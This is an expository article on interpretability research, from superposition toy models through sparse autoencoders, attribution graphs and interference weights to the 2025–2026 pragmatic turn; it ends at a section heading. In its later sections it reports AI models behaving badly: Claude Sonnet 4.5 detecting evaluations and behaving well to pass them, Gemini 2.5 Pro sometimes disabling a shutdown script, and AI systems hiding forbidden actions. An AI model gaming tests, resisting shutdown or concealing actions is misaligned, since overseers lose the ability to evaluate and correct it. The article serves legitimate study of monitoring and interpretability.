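$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \, \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

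where $\|W_i\|$ is the length of the arrow. The first sum is small if the network represents its features well. The second is the interference between them. If an overlap is negative, the ReLU turns the false signal into zero, so it costs nothing. That is why opposite arrows, whose overlap is $-1$, are the first form of sharing to appear. A small positive overlap is also harmless if the constant $b_j$ is negative enough to cancel it.

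In a regular pentagon, the arrows are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the overlap between neighbours is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and between arrows that are not neighbours it is $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. When only the first feature is present, at full strength, and $b = 0$, the network recovers

$$\text{ReLU}(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31) = (1,\ 0.31,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.31)$$

The ReLU has removed two of the four false signals. The network can remove the other two by lengthening every arrow to about 1.2 and setting each constant to $-0.45$, which gives exactly $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. But these settings distort weaker signals, so a feature present at 0.5 comes out at 0.28. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had only a slightly negative constant, with somewhat longer arrows to compensate.

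The network reconstructs its input poorly when two features are present at once. If the first and third are both present at full strength, and $b = 0$ again, each comes out at $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. The second feature, which lies between them and is absent, comes out at $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$, so the network misses the two features that are present and detects one that isn't. With each feature present 10% of the time, only about 8% of inputs contain two or more of the five, so storing all five is still worth it. If each were present half the time, 81% of inputs would contain two or more.

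The arrows look more crowded on paper than they would be in a real network, which has thousands of dimensions. The number of directions that can all be at right angles to each other equals the number of dimensions, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So a large network could in principle store far more features than it has neurons, with little overlap between any two.

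### From the toy to real networks

Storing features is easier than computing with them, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate absolute values. The exact method, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, takes two neurons for each feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. When the features were rare enough, a network with 40 neurons represented more than 40 of them, with some errors. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

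In these experiments, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while the others shared. Many of the shared neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations of such a neuron would think it had a single meaning. Language models seemed to show the same pattern, as their neurons were often easy to interpret at their strongest activations and confusing at weaker ones.

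The resemblance is suggestive, but other mechanisms could also produce such neurons. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, repeated the basic toy experiments and got the same results, which shows that superposition occurs in networks like these. The Redwood team also found that the amount of superposition depends on the function that replaces ReLU. These experiments could not show how much superposition a large language model has. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the pentagons and other neat shapes were partly specific to the toy models.

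### What solving superposition would bring

If the superposition hypothesis holds for real models, a list of neurons is not a list of features, and reading the weights between neurons can mislead. Simpler safety checks can also mislead, such as comparing a model's activations with those recorded during known cases of deception. Unrelated features partly overlap in superposition, so the two sets of activations could look alike even when the model is not being deceptive.

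Elhage and colleagues defined a solution to superposition as any method that lets researchers list all of a model's features. A complete list would cover everything the model can represent, including dangers that nobody had thought to test for. They called this the most promising path they could see to being able to say that a model will not do certain harmful things. This goal is much bolder than the one in "Zoom In", though neither has a date.

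Even a complete list of features would not be enough. A model that knows about the world needs some representation of deception, if only to understand a novel, so finding a "deception" feature would prove little. Elhage and colleagues thought researchers might instead show that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which would require understanding the circuits too. In a 2023 talk, Olah said that unless researchers understood superposition, unknown behaviour could always appear suddenly, and that much of the field's value for safety would "rise and fall" on the problem.

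Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition. The first was to train models without it, which is easy in a toy model if developers add a penalty for large activations and accept a higher error. The error might rise much more in a large language model, because such models represent a great many rare things. Nicholas Schiefer, who had worked on the original study, and two researchers from outside Anthropic, Adam Jermyn and Evan Hubinger, soon reported toy models whose neurons each had one meaning, in at least some cases with little or no increase in error. These models were far simpler than a language model. The second way was to leave the model as it is and search its activations for the directions that correspond to features. The third was to reduce superposition during training and use the search to deal with what remained.

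Searching for features after training does not harm the model's performance, but it means finding an unknown number of directions in a very large space, with no list of correct ones to check against. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, first tried it on made-up data whose features they knew. They had some early success in recovering those features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features.

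## Features and circuits, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 two research groups, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders to find understandable features in real language models. Nobody yet had a firm definition of a feature. That May, members of the Anthropic team, whose whole programme depended on features, wrote on their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is".

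### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, every layer of neurons produces a list of activations. A sparse autoencoder takes one such list, $x$, and its encoder turns it into a longer list, $f$, with one number for each feature in a dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from those numbers:

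$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are lists of constants. Each column of $W_d$ is an arrow in the space of activations and gives the direction of one feature. The decoder adds up the arrows of the active features, each at its own strength. A training program adjusts all these numbers to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

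The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which are never negative, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. This term penalizes the use of features, so a higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Either the arrows must have a fixed length or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the arrows long.

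Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features. Their arrows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose that the encoder uses the same arrows as its weights, that all the constants are zero and that $\lambda = 0.2$. If the neurons output $x = (2, 0)$, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}(2, -1, -1) = (2, 0, 0), \qquad \hat{x} = 2 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0)$$

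The reconstruction is perfect and the loss is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.40$. The three arrows sum to zero, so $f = (3, 1, 1)$ would rebuild $x$ just as well, but its loss is $0.2 \times 5 = 1.00$. Without the penalty, the explanation with one active feature and the one with three would have the same loss.

The penalty also trains the autoencoder to understate the strength of the features it finds, a fault that researchers call shrinkage. For example, setting the encoder's constants to $-0.1$ lowers the first activation to 1.9 and slightly reduces the loss, to $0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 1.9 = 0.39$.

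The loss doesn't measure what a feature means or how the model uses it. A low loss shows that a few directions are enough to rebuild the activations, but the model might compute with something else. Researchers have to test separately whether the model uses a feature, by changing the feature and watching what the model does.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up when they found that a neuron could have several meanings even without it.

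Their explanation uses a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own word. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would produce a language model whose neurons each had a single meaning.

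The researchers left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers focused on one with 4,096. It included features for Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron responded in the same way, and the one whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers then trained a second model from a different random start, and its dictionary contained an Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those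 of the first.

This was better evidence than anyone had produced for most neurons in a language model, but Bricken and colleagues had deliberately chosen features that were easy to test. They also looked for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality and did not find a satisfactory one.

The announcement, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, was more confident. The team felt, "for the first time", that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". They gave no date and described only the next obstacle, so they did not promise an end to scientific problems. Still, a reader could fairly have concluded that the hardest scientific problem was solved and that the rest was mostly building bigger autoencoders.

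Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported results from bigger dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output.

| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Features left, approximately | Features for San Francisco |
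|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token. Together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many of the features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code, including a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence. Raising this feature made the model produce a false error message for working code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that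 broken code would have produced without the bug.

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, flattery and biological weapons. In one test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, though it cannot. When the researchers amplified a feature for inner conflict, or one for honesty, the model revealed the word. Like Elhage and colleagues before them, they warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features. They had chosen the forgetting example because it reliably produced an untrue answer, and it does not show how often amplifying a feature would prevent deception that nobody had spotted.

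### The obstacles of 2024

In the same paper, Templeton and colleagues described some of their remaining problems as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address". This is hard to reconcile with the announcement that much of the same team made the previous October.

Researchers had no correct dictionary of features to compare theirs with. They could measure precisely how the loss fell as the autoencoders grew, but the loss was only a proxy for what they wanted, an understandable account of the model. They didn't know how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, or how to recognise a good balance between the two.

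They also believed that many features were spread across several layers, so an autoencoder trained at one layer would capture only part of each. Working on the residual stream helped with earlier layers but not with later ones. Other problems concerned how features connect to attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones in a language model. Even a complete set of features and circuits would be too large for people to read.

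The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features, some 80 times as many as they had. They thought extracting every feature from every layer would require much more computing power than training the model did. This was partly an engineering problem, but more money could not reasonably fix it without a better method.

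In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, perhaps followed by the difficulty of getting from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. Researchers had since made a lot of progress on superposition, and he now saw five further hurdles, followed by a final challenge, to "actually understand the neural network". He was optimistic because researchers could work on several of the hurdles at once, whereas superposition had blocked progress on almost everything else.

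Some of these obstacles were therefore old ones that had become more visible, and Olah had been open about them. But finishing one stage had also made the remaining work look larger. An interpretability researcher who had read only the October announcement would have expected the remaining work to consist of engineering tasks.

### Were the features the right units?

The missing 35% of the variance was clearly not just noise. Researchers can test this by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of informal research notes, Bushnaq estimated that doing this at one layer with a leading autoencoder usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The exact fraction is uncertain because he extrapolated from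 general trends in how models improve with more training. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which could make the damage worse.

This also supports a complaint in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion. One participant saw the autoencoder results as a positive sign but thought the field was still far from success because its explanations accounted for little of what models can do.

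Olah compared the features the team had not found to dark matter. Claude has information about small coffee shops and street corners in San Francisco, while the dictionary had features only for some of the neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have a hundred times as many features as the team had found, most of them very rare. Olah thought features below a certain frequency might be impossible to isolate without a breakthrough. But a gap in the dictionary doesn't prove that the team missed a separate feature, because the model could represent a coffee shop by combining more general features, as Templeton and colleagues suggested for cities.

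A different difficulty is that a feature can split as the dictionary grows. In the table's San Francisco column, the smallest dictionary has one feature for the city, and the largest has 11 more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in their small model, and Anthropic's announcement described dictionary size as a knob for viewing the model at different resolutions. That is a reasonable way to use it, but it means that the researcher's choice of size helps determine what counts as a feature. This is a problem if the features are supposed to be a list of the model's basic parts, because the existing entries in such a list should not change when someone makes it longer.

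The team had already met this problem with a much simpler network, one that recognises handwritten digits. They reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024 that they had found features that each matched a particular way of writing a digit. They hoped the error would stop falling sharply once the dictionary reached the right size, but it didn't. They could get a low error only with many active features per image or about as many features as there were images, which suggests that some features were just groups of similar examples. They wrote that the language model results had the same weakness, since there was no clear evidence that the features, though they made sense, were the "true features" or that the team had found them all.

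Even the names of the features were approximate. Researchers usually name a feature after the text on which it is active. Reading that text shows whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature misses other text about the same concept. The Anthropic team tested for such misses by having Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages. The features did not respond to all the relevant passages, and several seemed to cover a broad topic together. Someone monitoring a single "deception" feature could therefore miss cases of deception.

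In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published the results of a more practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that researchers had used for years. A probe computes a score

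$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

directly from the model's activations $x$. A training program sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that were not in their training examples. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on similar requests but clearly worse on new kinds. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on new kinds of requests, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information the probe needed.

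If features were the natural units in which the model represents harm, a few of them should have been enough, and they should have generalized to new cases at least as well as a probe. This is only one task, and better autoencoders might narrow the gap, but tasks like this one were why people hoped features would be useful for safety.

Templeton and colleagues had made a different comparison, with a result more favourable to autoencoders. They built probes from only the handful of examples they had used to find each feature. They could not interpret these probes, and usually could not use them to steer the model even where the feature worked. The two results are compatible. Someone who knows what to look for and has plenty of labelled examples is probably better off with a probe. An autoencoder is more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as the inner-conflict feature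 in the forgetting test. An incomplete dictionary matters most in that kind of search, because nobody can tell which unexpected features it has missed.

### How the model gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not explain how a model reaches an answer. Templeton and colleagues had begun to study this by having Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer Sacramento, the model has to work out that the state is California. The researchers found active features for some of the expected intermediate steps and estimated how much each contributed to the answer. But they examined only one layer, so they could not follow the steps from beginning to end.

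In March 2025, two companion papers from Anthropic did this with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another while a model processes a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method replaces the autoencoder with a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the output, so its features can substitute for the neurons' computation. Anthropic's team experimented with transcoders in January 2024 because they make connections between features much easier to calculate. In the 2025 version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, to try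 to handle features spread over several layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

Replacing all of a model's neurons with transcoder features makes the model easier to study, but the replacement only approximates the original. In a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and hold these fixed in the replacement. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the original neurons' output and the transcoder's. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

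With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple multiplication. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its total connection to a target $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

If a feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, for example, it contributes 2 to its target. The target's total input is the sum of all such contributions and a constant. The researchers draw each active feature as a node and each contribution as an edge, remove the nodes and edges that have little effect on the answer, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

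Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas and for the idea of a state activate features for Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, these make the output "Austin" more likely. The graph also shows a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use an association as well as the two-step route.

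A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model might reach the same answer in a different way. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added the California features from a similar prompt, and the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step before naming the capital. Biologists could rarely run this kind of causal test on the contacts and bound proteins in the ENCODE maps.

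The method did not work this well on most prompts; Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of those they had tried. The published examples came from these successes, and even they showed only a small part of what the model was doing. A quarter is impressive for such a new method, and researchers can make interesting discoveries without it working every time. But someone investigating why a model had done something dangerous would need it to work on the particular prompt that led to the behavior.

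Several things are missing from the graphs. Error terms appear as nodes with no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. The graphs also show only active features, which makes it hard to explain why the model did not do something, for instance when one feature keeps another switched off. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, the basic graphs do not explain where those patterns came from. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by copying the letter B, the graph can show the copying but not how the model picked out B, which is the main thing to explain. In July 2025 Anthropic's team added a way to trace an attention pattern back to pairs of features, though this made the graphs more complicated.

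A circuit diagram may also not be the only one that fits. Researchers commonly assume that circuits with different parts carry out different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and concluded that many circuits can reflect a single mechanism. Two teams could therefore publish different diagrams of the same mechanism, and nobody should read either as a unique parts list.

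### Connections that do not help the model

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. To know how a model will behave in general, researchers would need to read the connections directly, as Olah and colleagues had done with the windows and wheels of the car detector. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that researchers studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid a problem with reading the connections directly.

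The problem comes from superposition. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The weight between two features depends on how much the direction one writes to overlaps with the direction the other reads from. With so few dimensions, many of these directions overlap, so many pairs of features have a connection that serves no purpose. Researchers call these connections interference weights.

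Two random arrows of length 1 in a space with 256 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$, positive or negative. But among 4,096 random overlaps with the same arrow, the largest will usually be about 0.2, so a search for the strongest connections is likely to turn up some accidental ones.

Bricken and colleagues suspected interference in 2023, when they found that many of the output weights of their two Arabic features had little in common. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson identified individual interference weights in a trained model and measured the damage they did, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model had one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features and wrote out the weight of every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs.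 There were about 331 million of these weights, more than a hundred times the model's parameter count.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the fragment "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight has any effect, it makes the model's predictions worse. The model still gets the word right because each prediction combines several sources. The direct path from "IN" favours "Mrs", the path through attention favours "ely" and the path through the neurons favours "ATION". None of them ranks "E" first, but all score it fairly highly, so its combined score is the highest. An explanation based only on the strongest connections would be thoroughly wrong.

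To sort useful weights from useless ones, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \text{Var}_p(a) \big]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, $p$ lists the model's probabilities for those tokens, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the training text. Contributions to likely tokens count more toward the variance. If a weight adds $a$ to the score of only one token, which has probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)a^2$. Adding 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001 gives an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while adding only 1 to the score of a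 token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is more common after "IN". Size was not always misleading, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to parts of Chinese characters, as one would expect.

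Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed and could not be separated by effectiveness. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

That still left far too many weights. In a random sample of 7,765, nearly half were helpful on average, which implies more than 150 million in the model, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Under a looser standard, the team estimated that preserving 90% of the weights' total helpfulness would take 2.43% of them, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%. The model has only one layer and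 is small enough for the researchers to use measurements that would be impractical on a leading commercial model.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training models in which most weights are zero. The circuits are smaller and easier to read, but the models are less capable. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which such circuits were easy to understand but could misrepresent what the model was computing.

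Turner and colleagues concluded that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a model's circuits as a whole, and they doubted that a better way of ranking weights would help much. They thought the best hope was to find different units, such as parts of speech or whole languages, in which the same model might have far fewer important connections. Researchers therefore again faced the question of what to count as a part. Some had already returned to the oldest candidate, the neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons could describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features.

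## Narrower goals and a return to neurons, 2025 to 2026

Researchers returned to studying neurons as two of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were moving away from the goal of explaining whole networks. The teams had decided that a full explanation was too far off, or less urgent than the problems AI models were already causing. Some of the researchers who returned to neurons argued that networks had always been readable.

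### DeepMind's change of plan

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, was one of the researchers who searched for French neurons in 2023 and gave reasons from biology to expect that full interpretability was possible. Robert Wiblin interviewed him in 2025 for the podcast *80,000 Hours* and reported in the introduction that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead" and saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, so a shortage of people no longer explained much of its failure to reach that understanding.

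*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, quotes Nanda's reasons. Models turned out to contain "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and he did not expect researchers to understand enough of it to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". Dario Amodei had hoped for something close to such guarantees in April of the same year, when he wrote that interpretability could help set bounds on a model's errors.

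On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team now chose problems that mattered for making artificial general intelligence go well, and used whatever method worked. Rapid progress in AI had made it possible to study new safety problems experimentally. The team also saw that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete explanations, while a nearly complete one still felt far out of reach.

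They had learned this from their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but they did not know what to conclude from an error that was lower and still not zero. They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as the comparison with linear probes. They therefore recommend that every project have a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run on today's models and that tracks the real goal. A bad proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score well on an easy test but miss a model that lies strategically.

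Their main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents being evaluated, and subtracted some multiple of it:

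$$x' = x - \alpha v$$

This method is called steering. With the direction weakened, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% may not be the true rate. But the original 0% was clearly wrong, and the model's answers alone had not revealed the error. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of plan.

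Sometimes the simplest method does not involve a model's internals. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro received notice while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

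Nanda and colleagues say the new approach is something broader, not really mechanistic interpretability. They do not call the old goal impossible, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. One reader objected that nobody could have planned the effects of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, least of all by considering only ideas likely to produce results within 10 years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a forum post, argues that interpretability methods add overhead but have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so only work that beats the benchmark continues, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

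That risk is real, but a test can also measure understanding. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it.

### Anthropic's reasons

A year later, Anthropic's team announced its own change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had historically been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

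One reason was that developers may soon catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Many current safety checks depend on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

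Another reason was the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, or which part of its situation led it to act. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues had come to doubt that full reverse-engineering was within reach. Lindsey's reasons would hold even if researchers were certain to have a full explanation in ten years.

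Both teams openly named the goal they were moving away from when they narrowed their promises, so anyone can check later successes against it. For example, a monitor could catch many kinds of misbehaviour without producing the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for in 2022.

### A second look at the cat and the car

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Three years later, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who had worked with Chris Olah on the image models and was now at Goodfire, calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

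One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues looked for this kind of shared shape and found none. The neuron also responds to cat legs, which a V shape fits less easily than cat faces. The new reading is plausible but less secure than the account of the curve detectors, which the researchers tested with curves they drew themselves.

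Cammarata has a stronger case against the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. The researchers showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published example. So the field's best-known example of superposition was probably a mistake, though the toy models still show that superposition can happen.

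The essay's most informative experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had originally found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look even messier. Engineers have since changed network designs to help the deeper layers learn. When Cammarata trained InceptionV1 with such changes, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

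Cammarata also trained versions of very different sizes, the largest 300 times the size of the smallest. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. This contradicts the prediction that networks with fewer neurons would combine more unrelated things in each one.

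This is good evidence about an image model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, but weaker evidence about language models. Language models have to deal with many more rare things, and the toy models predicted that rare features were the most likely to share neurons.

### How many neurons have one job

Many neurons in language models still seem to respond to several things. Cammarata explains most of these cases by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might think these responses were unrelated.

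The neurons in many current language models are slightly more complicated than those in InceptionV1. Each one computes two sums and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If $g \cdot x = 4$, SiLU gives about 3.93. The activation is then about 1.96 if $u \cdot x = 0.5$, and about $-1.96$ if $u \cdot x = -0.5$. One neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction, and Cammarata counts the two directions, or poles, separately.

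In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Earlier results were much worse. When Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their small model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

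The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because the studies used different models, tools and standards. Counting poles also raises the figure, since a neuron with one meaning at each pole counts as two clean poles. The 90% also depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and someone could reasonably call that one job or several. Cammarata did not think a single score was very important, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

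### Tests on a working model

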